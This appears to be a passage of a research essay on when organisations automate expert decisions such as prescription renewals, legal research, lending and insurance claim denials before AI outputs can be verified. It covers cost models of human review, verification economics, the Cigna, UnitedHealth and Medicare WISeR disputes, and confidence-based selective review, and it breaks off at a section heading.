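# Automating expert decisions when AI outputs cannot be reliably verified

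## Why some expert decisions are hard to check

An expert decision, such as renewing a prescription, citing precedent in a legal brief or granting a loan, is a judgement that normally needs a trained or licensed person. Hospitals, insurers, law firms and banks now hand some of these decisions to AI systems, in whole or in part. An AI system can produce a decision in seconds at little cost, but finding out whether it was right may take a specialist an afternoon, may take years, or may never be possible.

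Suppose a patient with high blood pressure asks for six more months of the same tablets. Renewing them is a mistake if the patient's kidneys have weakened since the last blood test, or if a newer drug interacts with the old one. *How Physicians Renew Electronic Prescriptions in Primary Care* describes renewal as a point at which a doctor can re-evaluate long-term treatment, so a wrong renewal is often a missed reassessment. Some of these mistakes are discovered when the patient is admitted to hospital. *Protocol for the PINCER trial*, which plans a test of ways to reduce medication errors, cites a Nottingham study that attributed 35% of drug-related admissions to unsafe prescribing and 26% to inadequate monitoring. Other mistakes might be noticed by a pharmacist or an emergency doctor, or by no one. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), objecting to a state pilot of AI renewals, warned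 that patients who refill without assessment may remain on outdated or suboptimal therapy for months or years.

Some errors in a legal brief can be found much sooner than others. If the brief cites an invented case, the opposing lawyer or the judge's clerk can find out within days by looking it up. If it leaves out the controlling precedent, the other side may cite it or the judge may happen to know it, but if neither happens, the client may lose without learning why.

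A loan refusal is wrong if the applicant would have repaid. The bank never learns whether they would have, because the applicant never gets the money. The applicant may suspect a mistake but cannot prove it.

A decision's ground truth is the fact that would settle whether it was right, such as the state of a patient's kidneys, the current law, or whether a borrower repaid a loan. Verification is finding out, by any means, whether a particular output is right. In human review, a person examines an output before it takes effect and can change or stop it. An audit is a check of some or all decisions after they have taken effect.

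Organisations often measure a stand-in for the ground truth, which can mislead them. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes a healthcare algorithm that seemed to treat racial groups alike when evaluators judged it by patients' medical costs. Researchers who looked more directly at health needs found significant disparities, because Black patients typically incurred lower costs than white patients with similar needs.

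People also confuse two measures of how well a check works. The detection rate is the share of wrong outputs that the check catches. The agreement rate is how often a reviewer accepts the AI's output. Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong. One reviewer rejects 40 of the wrong ones and 10 good ones. Another rejects 50 good ones and accepts every wrong one. Both have an agreement rate of 95%, but their detection rates are 80% and zero. Williams (2026) notes in *From Process to Evidence*, a study of New York's court rules on AI, that a high acceptance rate in legal work may reflect a reliable tool or a lenient reviewer. The 91% figure for physicians in the Utah pilot, reported in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, is an agreement rate. Such figures are common because an organisation can calculate them from its own logs,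 whereas it can calculate a detection rate only if it knows which outputs were wrong.

### Five obstacles to verification

The simplest obstacle is delay. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) call the wait for ground truth "feedback latency". They contrast a compiler error, which a programmer sees in milliseconds, with a venture capital investment, whose outcome takes years to emerge. In their model, a longer wait raises the cost of verification even if the checking takes little time, because someone remains answerable for the outcome throughout. Experience lowers this cost because a seasoned expert can often predict how a case will turn out. Delay also means that the evidence may be out of date when it arrives. AI models change continuously, as Williams notes, so by the time a five-year loan ends, the bank may have replaced the model that approved it.

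Some expert decisions are hard to check because the decision itself determines which outcomes anyone can observe, which researchers call the selective labels problem. A bank cannot see whether the people it turned away would have repaid, and a court cannot learn whether a defendant it held in jail would have skipped trial. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (Bücker, 2026) reanalysed 9,780 applications to a German bank that had accepted 63.4% of existing customers and only 6.5% of new ones. The bank therefore observed repayment for only a small share of new customers, about whom it already knew less.

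Testing a credit model only on accepted borrowers overstates its performance, because an earlier model picked those borrowers for looking safe. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, could avoid this because their data included loans that a lender had approved at random. Few studies have such data, because the lender has to lend to people it expects to default.

In principle, an analyst can correct for the missing outcomes more cheaply with a "shadow variable", a recorded characteristic that predicts repayment but played no part in the decision to lend. Bücker proved that this correction tends to fail when a lender builds its score to predict default, because the score will already use any characteristic that helps predict default, and a characteristic the score uses can't be a shadow variable. The exception is a characteristic that predicts default only in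 a way the score cannot represent, such as a threshold effect in a purely linear score. None of the 13 characteristics in the German data qualified as a shadow variable.

Experts may also disagree about what the right answer is. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, studied a dataset in which 186 physicians judged whether AI answers to health questions met written criteria. The physicians split on 22.5% of 29,511 cases, though most cases had only two graders. Differences in individual strictness explained little of this, as the physician's identity accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in grades. Physicians mostly agreed about clearly good and clearly bad answers and split over borderline ones. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing more than doubled the odds of a split, but fuller information would settle only a small share of the disputes.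 The same paper cites a study of breast biopsies in which pathologists reached 75.3% concordance overall but 48% on cases of atypia, the borderline category. In law, Williams observes, what counts as correct depends on jurisdiction, existing doctrine and the client's strategy. When experts disagree like this, a second opinion measures agreement with a second expert, and an organisation would be wrong to record it as accuracy.

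Some work takes as long to check as to do. Williams separates errors of commission, such as a misquoted source, from errors of omission, such as a missed authority. A reviewer can compare a quotation with the original in a minute, but has to repeat the research to find a missing case, because nothing in the brief points to it. *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (University of Auckland, 2025) sets out a more general hypothesis from the legal scholar Joshua Yuvaraj: any gain in efficiency brings a correspondingly greater burden of verification, so AI will often be worth little to lawyers. *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a reply in the Canadian legal magazine Slaw, objects that the argument rests on no robust new evidence, and that lawyers adopt AI for parts of a file where it helps. The objection is fair, and the hypothesis looks plausible for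 legal research but much less so for tasks that can be checked quickly. *The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026), a study of document work in financial services, makes roughly the same distinction between a tool that extracts fields from a document, which pays for itself even if a person checks everything, and a tool for judgement-heavy work, which does not.

Finally, decisions are hard to check when the worst errors are very rare. Methotrexate, a common arthritis drug, is normally taken once a week, and a patient who takes it daily by mistake can die. Suppose a system that renews prescriptions makes one error that serious in every 1,000 decisions. An auditor who checks 300 renewals has about a 74% chance of finding none (0.999 to the power of 300). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000, the auditor needs to check about 3,000 renewals in a row without finding such an error.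 For a rate below one in 10,000, the auditor needs about 30,000. Better models make the audit harder because auditors have to check more good outputs to find each error.

Large samples do not help if the serious errors are in cases whose outcomes nobody sees. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) gives an example that can be restated for loans. A bank knows the outcome for a quarter of its applicants, and half of those applicants repaid. One model predicts that everybody repays and another that everybody defaults, so each is wrong on half of the bank's records. If all the unseen applicants would have repaid, the first model's error rate on the half of all applicants where it does worst is 25%, and the second model's is 100%. If they would all have defaulted, the two rates are reversed. The bank cannot find out which model is the dangerous one by collecting more records of the same kind.

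Finding some of the missing outcomes can narrow the uncertainty quickly. Mansouri hid known loan outcomes and then restored about 16% of them. Restoring the ones that mattered most removed a median of 61% of the estimated ambiguity about large errors, compared with 16% when they were chosen at random. A hospital could do something similar by tracing patients who went elsewhere for treatment. This works only if the outcome exists, and a refused borrower has no repayment outcome to find.

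### Uncheckable, too costly to check, and unchecked

These obstacles do not all call for the same response. Some outputs, such as an individual loan refusal, cannot be checked however many reviewers an organisation has. Liu and colleagues give another example. A tool that predicts reoffending needs data on who actually commits crimes, and arrest records are a poor guide to that. In such cases, the organisation can change what it measures, or change how it makes the decision so that it produces evidence. For example, a bank can approve some applicants at random to learn how often its model misjudges people of a certain kind, although this still cannot show that a particular refusal was wrong.

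Other outputs can be checked, but checking them costs too much. A law firm could redo all the research behind every brief, and a hospital could put three pathologists on every biopsy. Catalini and colleagues place the limit at the point where verification costs more than anyone is willing to pay for safety on that task. The limit depends on the price of expertise and on the stakes, so the same firm might repeat the research for a merger dispute but not for a parking fine.

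Some outputs are easy to check but go unchecked. Looking up a citation takes minutes, yet lawyers have repeatedly filed briefs with invented ones. The causes are workload, habit and incentives, and better measurement would not fix them. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* leaves this failure out of its model, which treats every output that someone could affordably verify as verified. The model therefore overestimates how much checking happens in ordinary offices.

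### Average accuracy and the output in hand

Weak models don't explain all of this. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) found that AI agents had become so accurate on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published scientific results, that accuracy scores no longer distinguish them well. All four models in Ahuja's trials extracted fields from fund documents with accuracy that rounded to 100%.

A benchmark like CORE-Bench scores a system by its average accuracy over a fixed set of tasks with known answers. A doctor or loan officer has to judge a single output without an answer key. The average also doesn't show whether a system's failures are predictable. If a system is 90% accurate because it always fails the same tenth of its tasks, users can learn which tasks to do themselves. They can't do this with a system that fails any given task one time in ten, even though its average is the same.

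In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure this difference by running each task several times. If p is the share of runs in which the system succeeds at a task, its consistency is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks. The system with fixed failures scores 1, and the system with random failures scores 0.64. They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* offers some counter-evidence, since the more accurate agents in a small sample were also more consistent. Newer models may well have narrowed the gap, but they would still need testing for it, because one good run is weak evidence of reliability. Ahuja tried 72 combinations of task, model and set-up, and 57 of them produced a fully correct result on a single run of a single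 case. Only 32 met a stricter standard that also covered repeatability, genuine citations and informative confidence.

A system's stated confidence helps less than one might expect in judging whether a particular output is right. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the system is right. A system that attaches "90% confident" to every output and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but users still can't tell which tenth to distrust. To tell, they need discrimination, which means higher confidence on right outputs than on wrong ones. It is usually measured as the chance that a randomly chosen right output has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, while discrimination had generally improved on a customer-service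 benchmark but not on one of open-ended research tasks. When Ahuja's models summarised real fund filings, they were right about 96% of the time, but their discrimination was 0.52.

Answer keys can be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues had to drop 24 of 50 airline tasks from the customer-service benchmark because earlier researchers had found errors in their keys. Because of one faulty key in Ahuja's study, two models were marked wrong for correct answers, and a third, which shared the error, looked perfect. Automated scoring doesn't reveal these errors. A fixed scoring rule gives the same result every time, but it can be "reliable and wrong simultaneously", according to *Measurement Without Validity* (2026).

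Rabanser and colleagues conclude that an agent which succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system, because a person using an assistant can catch its failures. That is reasonable for computer code, which a programmer can run and test. But if a legal brief omits a precedent, the person checking it may have no quicker way to find the omission than to redo the work.

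## Why organisations automate before they can check

An organisation that uses an AI system can save money on professionals' time from the first day, long before it knows how often the system is wrong. It discovers the mistakes later, if at all, and much of the harm falls on patients, clients or borrowers. Whether the organisation pays for checking therefore depends on who bears that harm as well as on how good the system is.

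### The cost of one decision

Suppose a professional costs w per decision and an AI system costs a. The AI errs at rate e. Human review costs r per decision and catches a share d of the errors (the detection rate). Each error that gets through causes harm worth L, and the organisation bears a share s of that harm in refunds, lawsuits and lost customers.

Reviewing an output prevents d × e errors on average. That is worth d·e·L to society, but the organisation counts only its own share, d·e·s·L. If the cost of review, r, falls between these two values, the organisation will skip a review that would benefit society overall.

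In a hypothetical example, a professional costs $60 per decision and is wrong 3% of the time, while an AI costs $1 and is wrong 2% of the time. Reviewing an AI decision costs $20 and catches 60% of the AI's errors, so 0.8% of reviewed decisions are still wrong. Each error does $3,000 of harm, of which the organisation bears a quarter, or $750.

| | Cost to the organisation | Cost to society |
|---|---|---|
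| Human decision | $60 + 3% × $750 = $82.50 | $60 + 3% × $3,000 = $150 |
| AI without review | $1 + 2% × $750 = $16 | $1 + 2% × $3,000 = $61 |
| AI with review | $21 + 0.8% × $750 = $27 | $21 + 0.8% × $3,000 = $45 |

The organisation picks AI without review, although AI with review is best for society. Adding review would cost the organisation a net $11 per decision and save everyone else $27. Even without review, the AI is much better for society than the professional was, so simply banning it would make things worse.

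The organisation would choose review on its own if it bore more than about 56% of the harm. With the other numbers unchanged, it would also choose review if the AI's error rate were above 4.4%, but review benefits society at any rate above 1.1%. Between those two rates, the organisation skips review that would benefit society, and an improving AI can move it into that range. At an error rate of 5%, the organisation reviews everything, and 2% of its decisions are still wrong after review. If a better model cuts the error rate to 2%, the organisation stops reviewing, and its customers see as many errors as before.

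The problem is worse for decisions that no reviewer can usefully check, where the organisation has to choose between the professional and the AI alone. An AI that errs 10% of the time would cost the organisation $76 per decision, less than the professional's $82.50, so it would replace people who make less than a third as many mistakes. The cost to society would double, from $150 to $301.

All of this assumes that the organisation knows the AI's error rate, which it can learn only by checking. If only a quarter of the errors come to light, the organisation will record an error rate of 0.5%, and review will seem to be worth $2.25 per decision when it is worth $9. A cautious organisation might wait for better evidence, but it would be giving up a certain saving of $59 per decision to avoid errors it has not seen.

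In Social Europe's *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (2026), the economist Carl Benedikt Frey calls the cost of checking AI output a "verification tax". By his account, the net gain from AI is the time saved in producing a draft minus the time spent checking it. Frey contrasts a customer-support assistant that raised productivity by about 14%, on standardised tasks whose results were easy to judge, with a trial in which experienced programmers took about 19% longer with AI tools. The trial used older tools, so its figure may well be out of date. Frey expects the tax to hold down productivity growth, but that follows only if organisations do the checking. In the example above, checking would take $20 of a $59 saving, so the organisation does better by skipping it. Sometimes another party does the checking instead. When the Wall Street law firm Sullivan & Cromwell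 filed an emergency motion containing fabricated citations, opposing counsel caught them.

### Two cost curves

Catalini and colleagues apply similar reasoning to a whole economy of tasks. Each task in their model has two costs. The cost to automate is the task's difficulty divided by the product of computing power and accumulated knowledge, so it falls as computing power grows. The cost to verify is:

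wage × feedback delay ÷ experience

Experienced experts check faster but charge more, so using them can either raise or lower the cost of verification. For example, an expert who needs half the time but earns three times the hourly wage makes verification 50% more expensive.

A firm automates a task when the cost to automate is below the human wage. It can afford to verify the task when the cost to verify is below a "verification budget", the most that anyone will pay for safety on it. These two conditions sort all work into four zones:

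| | Affordable to verify | Too costly to verify |
|---|---|---|
| AI is cheaper than a person | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| AI is dearer than a person | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

Early AI products were mostly in the first zone. People used AI for chat, images and short pieces of code because they could judge the results in seconds. The paper warns about the Runaway Risk Zone, where firms have a strong incentive to use AI but cannot afford to check whether it is right.

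The measurability gap is the share of tasks that AI can do at an acceptable cost minus the share that people can afford to verify. The paper acknowledges that this gap is only a rough guide to the size of the Runaway Risk Zone, the set of tasks that are cheap to automate but too costly to verify. Suppose AI can affordably do 70% of tasks and people can afford to verify 50%, but only 30% of tasks are in both groups. The gap is 20 percentage points, but the zone contains 40% of all tasks.

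Work in that zone creates what the paper calls a "Trojan Horse" externality, a cost that firms impose on others by deploying AI they have not verified. Its size is:

(1 − alignment) × unverified share of AI work × total AI work

Alignment here is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how closely the AI's output follows what people intended. In the example, four-sevenths of the AI's work is unverified. If alignment is 0.9, about 5.7% of all the AI's work departs from what people intended without anyone noticing.

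The verification budget connects the two models. In the base numbers, automation costs $1 against a wage of $60, and verification costs $20. The organisation's budget, which is the value to it of the errors that review would catch, is only $9, so the task falls in the Runaway Risk Zone. Society's budget would be $36, which would put the same task in the Safe Industrial Zone. A task can therefore be "too costly to verify" simply because the decision-maker bears too little of the harm.

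Catalini and colleagues also predict that the gap will widen. As computing power grows without limit, the share of tasks AI can affordably do approaches 100%. The share that people can verify depends on human experience, which they expect to shrink as automation removes the junior work that builds it. The prediction follows almost directly from these assumptions, so the assumptions are what need testing.

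The least convincing assumption in the full model is that only verified AI work adds to what the economy can produce. A decision can be right without anyone checking it. The unreviewed AI in the base example is right 98% of the time and reduces the cost to society from $150 to $61. If such work counts as worthless, the model will overstate the damage from deploying it.

The formula also penalises delay too heavily. Doubling the wait for an outcome doubles the cost to verify, because somebody remains answerable for longer. That is a real cost, but it should depend on how likely an error is and how much harm it would do, and the formula includes neither. A bank can also wait for the outcomes of 10,000 loans at once without keeping a loan officer occupied on each one.

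The model is too optimistic about verification because it treats checking as all or nothing, with no detection rate. A task counts as safe if people have the resources to check it, even if their check would miss 40% of the errors.

The prediction of a widening gap depends most on the assumption that verification stays tied to human time. The paper allows for better monitoring tools, which would shorten the feedback delay. It is much more pessimistic about using AI to check AI, because the two systems may share blind spots, and its model assumes a large penalty for this. The concern is reasonable, but the size of the effect needs to be measured. If AI checkers turn out to make fairly independent mistakes, the gap could narrow. The simplified version of the model also holds wages and verification budgets fixed, although the paper notes that insurance and liability could raise the budgets.

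The paper is theoretical and does not estimate how large the gap is in medicine, law or finance. MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow's AI economy, what's the role of humans?* (2026), a press release about what it calls a working paper, lists as a finding that the time people need to check AI's work is "fixed by biology", but in the paper this is closer to a premise. The historical precedents are suggestive at best. One is Zillow Offers, a house-buying business that collapsed in 2021 after its pricing model overvalued homes. Zillow bore the losses itself, so the case illustrates the danger of slow feedback but not of losses imposed on others.

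### Health insurers and denied claims

Denied insurance claims are a better example of costs that fall on others. In the base numbers, every mistake costs the organisation something, but a health insurer that wrongly refuses to pay for treatment may at first save the price of the treatment. It loses that saving if the patient appeals and wins, and it may eventually lose members or face a regulator. Wrongly approving a claim costs the insurer money immediately, so it has more reason to look for mistaken approvals than for mistaken denials.

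The American insurer Cigna uses software called PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") to help decide some claims. Patients who sued in 2023 allege in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025) that Cigna's doctors used it to deny thousands of claims "en masse without meaningful medical review". If they are right, this was nominal review, which exists on paper but catches few or no errors. Nominal review is tempting because it costs almost nothing and still puts a doctor's name on the decision.

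Cigna called the suit "baseless". According to Hilton's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*, the company replied that the plaintiffs seemed to think every claim went through PxDx, when only a small subset of services did.

The courts have not settled who is right. In spring 2025, Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025) reported that Judge Dale Drozd had dismissed the claims for denied benefits because the plaintiffs had not alleged enough facts, but had allowed them to amend those claims. Drozd let claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition go ahead because, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025), Cigna's own rules required a doctor to evaluate the need for care. InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna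 a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reported that he also accepted that three plaintiffs lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment. Patients may struggle to challenge a process when they cannot see whether it handled their claim.

Another plaintiff left the case in August 2026 under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), leaving two plaintiffs. Both sides were still taking evidence later that month. Their *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) proposed a deadline at the end of October for the request to certify a class of patients, with arguments over it running into March 2027. The court had already scheduled a trial for November 2027. A parallel class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

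UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth uses a tool called nH Predict to estimate, among other things, how long a patient will stay in a skilled nursing facility after leaving hospital. The tool influences decisions without formally making them. The plaintiffs in the dispute over nH Predict were members of Medicare Advantage plans, which are private alternatives to traditional Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older and disabled people. They allege that UnitedHealth used the tool in place of doctors to deny coverage.

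The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) cites a 2024 Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay had more than doubled after the company began using the contractor naviHealth and the tool nH Predict in 2019. Because UnitedHealth began using both together, it is hard to say which was responsible for the increase. The higher rate also doesn't show how many denials were wrong.

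In its *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), UnitedHealth Group rejects the central allegation, maintaining that only physicians deny care, that they consider each patient individually, and that they do not rely on nH Predict. Its care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and similar professionals, can approve care but not deny it. The company also points out that Congress designed Medicare Advantage partly to control costs, and that regulators expect plans to look for unnecessary care.

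UnitedHealth itself says, however, that coordinators use nH Predict to help set the dates for reviewing a patient's stay. At each review, the coordinator either extends the stay or refers the case to a physician, who may deny it. A prediction can therefore affect when a patient first faces a possible denial, even if the physician never looks at it. The company adds that coordinators set the schedule by their own clinical judgement. It employs about 2,000 coordinators and 122 physicians for this work, but those numbers do not measure how long a physician spends on each case or how many bad referrals they reject.

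The lawsuit may never produce an error rate either. In 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The surviving claims concern whether UnitedHealth kept a written promise that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make its decisions. In *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), the plaintiffs argue, as one theory of damages, that members overpaid for a plan that promised review by clinicians and did not provide it. They could win on that theory without proving that any particular denial was medically wrong.

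On 1 September 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) let UnitedHealth amend its answer to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, under which courts generally refuse to second-guess prices that a company has filed with a regulator. The court also gave the plaintiffs until mid-October to disclose their experts.

### Paying contractors for denials

Medicare itself now pays companies in a way that raises the same problem. Traditional Medicare has rarely required doctors to get approval before treating a patient. In January 2026 it began a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. For selected services, doctors there can either request approval in advance or provide the service and have the claim reviewed before Medicare pays. In each state, a technology company reviews the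 requests and claims with the help of AI. The pilot is due to end in December 2031, according to the *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare.

The companies earn a share of the money their denials save, and nothing for approvals. According to the *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, CMS calculates the payment for each denial by taking the service's average regional price and adjusting it by a discount, a payment rate and a score for the company's accuracy and timeliness.

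CMS has attached several safeguards to the pilot. A licensed clinician must review every denial. Doctors can resubmit a refused request as often as they like, and the company must handle each resubmission at its own expense. It earns at most one payment per patient for a given service, and it loses that payment if the denial is overturned. CMS also audits decisions, and can cut a company's pay or remove it for poor performance.

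These safeguards reduce the incentive to deny without removing it. Suppose a denial earns the company $300, the clinician's review costs $20, and handling a resubmission costs another $20. The company makes $280 if a wrong denial stands and loses $40 if it is overturned, so wrong denials are profitable on average when more than one in eight stand. Taking back the payment cancels the company's gain but does not charge it for the patient's delay or pain. Deterrence therefore has to come from CMS's audits, which work only if auditors review enough denials and can recognise the wrong ones.

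CMS found problems early. Between January and March 2026, it sent letters to four of the six companies about backlogs, missing paperwork and questionable patterns of denials, according to Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*. The letters became public through a lawsuit by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) draws on about 1,000 pages of records from the same lawsuit and describes widespread delays, denials and reports of patient harm. The foundation is an opponent in court and chose what to emphasise, but CMS's own letters support part of the account.

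*Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reports complaints from doctors and patients, along with federal officials' reply that advance approval helps to reduce fraud and contain costs. Medicare does have waste to cut. MedPAC (2026), which advises Congress on Medicare, puts the rate of improper payments in traditional Medicare at 6.55% for the 2025 financial year, although that figure includes payments with inadequate paperwork as well as payments for unnecessary care. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* expected the pilot to have a modest effect in its first year, because relatively few patients use the services it covers.

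In July 2026 the Senate voted along party lines to reject an attempt to end Medicare's prior authorization pilot, according to *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot* (Olsen, 2026). *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (Brown University School of Public Health, 2026) reports that researchers at Brown and the University of Minnesota have since found significant declines in the services the pilot covers. Medicare's accounts will show the savings whether the drop is avoided waste, as supporters can argue, or withheld care, as critics can. Settling that disagreement would require working out how many of the missing procedures patients needed.

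### Rare appeals and competition

An appeal can correct a wrong denial and make it costly to the insurer. But the patient has to suspect a mistake, understand the procedure and have the energy to pursue it, perhaps from a nursing home. Suppose an insurer wrongly refuses $3,000 of care, handling an appeal costs it $500, and every appeal against a wrong denial succeeds. If one patient in ten appeals, the insurer saves an average of $2,650 per wrong denial. It would break even only if about 86% appealed. If a reviewer paid $20 caught the mistake beforehand, the insurer would lose that $2,650 as well as the wages.

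When few patients appeal, an insurer also can't easily tell how often its denials are wrong. If patients challenge only one in ten wrong denials, the other nine look the same in the insurer's records as correct ones. Successful appeals show that some denials were wrong, but patients who appeal may have stronger cases than those who don't, so the insurer can't apply their success rate to everyone else. It could get a less biased estimate by having independent doctors re-examine a random sample of unchallenged denials, but it would be paying for a review that could show it owed patients money.

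Competition can push firms the same way. In the base example, a firm that reviews its AI's decisions has costs of $27 per decision, while a rival that does not has costs of $16. Over 100,000 decisions a year, the difference is $1.1 million. If customers cannot tell the two services apart, the careful firm has to charge more for something they cannot see or accept a lower profit. Catalini and colleagues argue that competitive pressure does not ease when verification is hard, but shifts firms towards deploying AI unverified. Insurers are adopting AI quickly. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the Medicare Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model* cites a 2025 survey in which 70% of health insurers were using AI for advance approvals or planned to within three years. The survey does not establish whether competition is the reason, or how much those insurers check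 the AI's decisions.

Competition can also reward checking when customers find out about mistakes. A law firm that cites invented cases in a court filing may be publicly embarrassed within days, and its clients can go elsewhere. Health insurance customers have much less information. UnitedHealth's members had a written promise that clinicians would make the decisions, but no practical way to check it when they chose a plan. The plaintiffs needed a court order to get documents about how the company's AI review board had supervised nH Predict.

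## Choosing which outputs a person checks

In the earlier example, reviewing every decision cost the organisation more than it gained, because 980 of every 1,000 reviews went to decisions that were already right. If the organisation could tell which decisions were doubtful, it could pay to review only those. Selective automation tries to do this by letting the AI decide some cases by itself and leaving the rest to people.

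In the usual method, the AI attaches a confidence score to each output. The organisation collects past cases whose right answers it knows and works out how often the AI was wrong at each level of confidence. It then picks a threshold above which errors seem rare enough to accept. New outputs above the threshold take effect immediately, and a person reviews the rest or decides those cases themselves.

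Suppose that the 200 least confident of every 1,000 decisions contain 16 of the 20 errors. Reviewing those 200 adds an average of $4 per decision across all 1,000 and catches 60% of the 16 errors, so 10.4 errors remain. If the confidence scores were unrelated to accuracy, the 200 would contain four errors, and 17.6 would remain after review.

| | Errors left per 1,000 | Cost to the organisation | Cost to society |
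|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 20 | $16.00 | $61.00 |
| Review of everything | 8 | $27.00 | $45.00 |
| Review of the least confident fifth, informative scores | 10.4 | $12.80 | $36.20 |
| Review of the least confident fifth, uninformative scores | 17.6 | $18.20 | $57.80 |

When scores are informative, selective review is the cheapest option for both the organisation and society, so the organisation would choose it without outside pressure. If the scores were uninformative, the organisation would go back to skipping review.

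Even with good scores, the organisation has to choose a threshold for review. As before, reviewing a decision is worth the cost to the organisation only if the chance of error is above 4.4%, and to society if it is above 1.1%, so the organisation would still leave decisions between the two unreviewed. The right threshold also depends on the stakes. If a mistake could do $300,000 of harm, a $20 review would be worthwhile for society whenever the chance of error was above one in 9,000. A clinic renewing prescriptions would therefore need a lower threshold for methotrexate than for hay fever tablets.

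### How much review the scores save

Mediocre scores were one reason AI systems failed a production standard in Ahuja's study of financial documents. Ahuja ran four models in three set-ups on six tasks, such as extracting fund terms, screening names against a list and reconciling accounts. Each task was repeated three times, which produced 5,093 scored items. Of the 57 combinations of model, task and set-up that passed a demonstration, 25 failed the stricter production standard. That standard required 99% of items to be right, repeated runs to agree, 95% of cited passages to be genuine, and discrimination of at least 0.70. Poor accuracy contributed to 22 of the failures and poor discrimination to 15. Three combinations failed only because their repeated runs disagreed.

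Ahuja then calculated how much of the output a person would have to review to keep the remaining errors to 1% of items. Ahuja set the threshold for review on half of the cases and tested it on the other half, because a firm has to choose its threshold in advance.

| Set-up | Share a person reviews | Error limit held |
|---|---|---|
| Model states no confidence | 100% | 20 of 20 combinations |
| Model cites sources and states its confidence | 49% | 17 of 20 |
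| Model also rereads and corrects its own output | 44% | 16 of 20 |

The 100% figure follows from the method, because a reviewer with no scores has no basis for skipping anything. The drop to 49% does reduce the work, but probably unevenly across tasks. The models made no mistakes in extracting fund terms, so a person could safely skip checking most of those outputs, but the models' confidence was almost useless on summaries of real filings.

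Self-checking does not seem worth the extra time. It took about 2.3 times as long as the plain set-up, and Ahuja detected no gain in accuracy. Even the reduction in human review is doubtful, because the threshold sent people only 44% of outputs when, in hindsight, 47% needed review to stay within the error limit. However, the number of combinations that stayed within the limit differed by only one between the two set-ups (17 versus 16). Ahuja is also a lone independent researcher, and four of the six tasks used synthetic documents that were cleaner than real ones, so the percentages are best taken as a first estimate.

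Scores from medical images can be much more informative. In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this double reading or to a system in which an AI risk score helped determine how many radiologists read each scan. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that one radiologist read scans that scored 1 to 9 and two read scans that scored 10. According to the review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, about 90% of scans had a single reader.

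Screening found 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other group, with the same rate of false alarms in both. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that, in an earlier analysis of the same trial, the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44.2%.

To calculate those percentages, the researchers had to wait for doctors to diagnose the cancers that screening had missed. Interval cancers are those diagnosed between screening rounds, or within two years of a woman's last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other, or 12% fewer with AI. The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. It did give good evidence against an increase of 20% or more, the limit the researchers had set in advance.

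The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis (finding cancers that would never have caused harm), so some of the extra detections may have been of little benefit. The AI also marked suspicious areas on the scans, and the trial cannot separate the effect of those marks from the effect of choosing which scans got a second reader. Every scan was read by at least one radiologist, so the trial does not show that a hospital could do without radiologists for low-scoring scans.

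How much work AI saves in a screening programme depends partly on the threshold chosen by whoever runs it. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of the research, therefore calls the reduction in workload "a configuration parameter, not a property of the technology". A vendor's promise to halve the work is hard to judge without knowing how many errors get through at the threshold that achieves this.

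### When new cases differ from old ones

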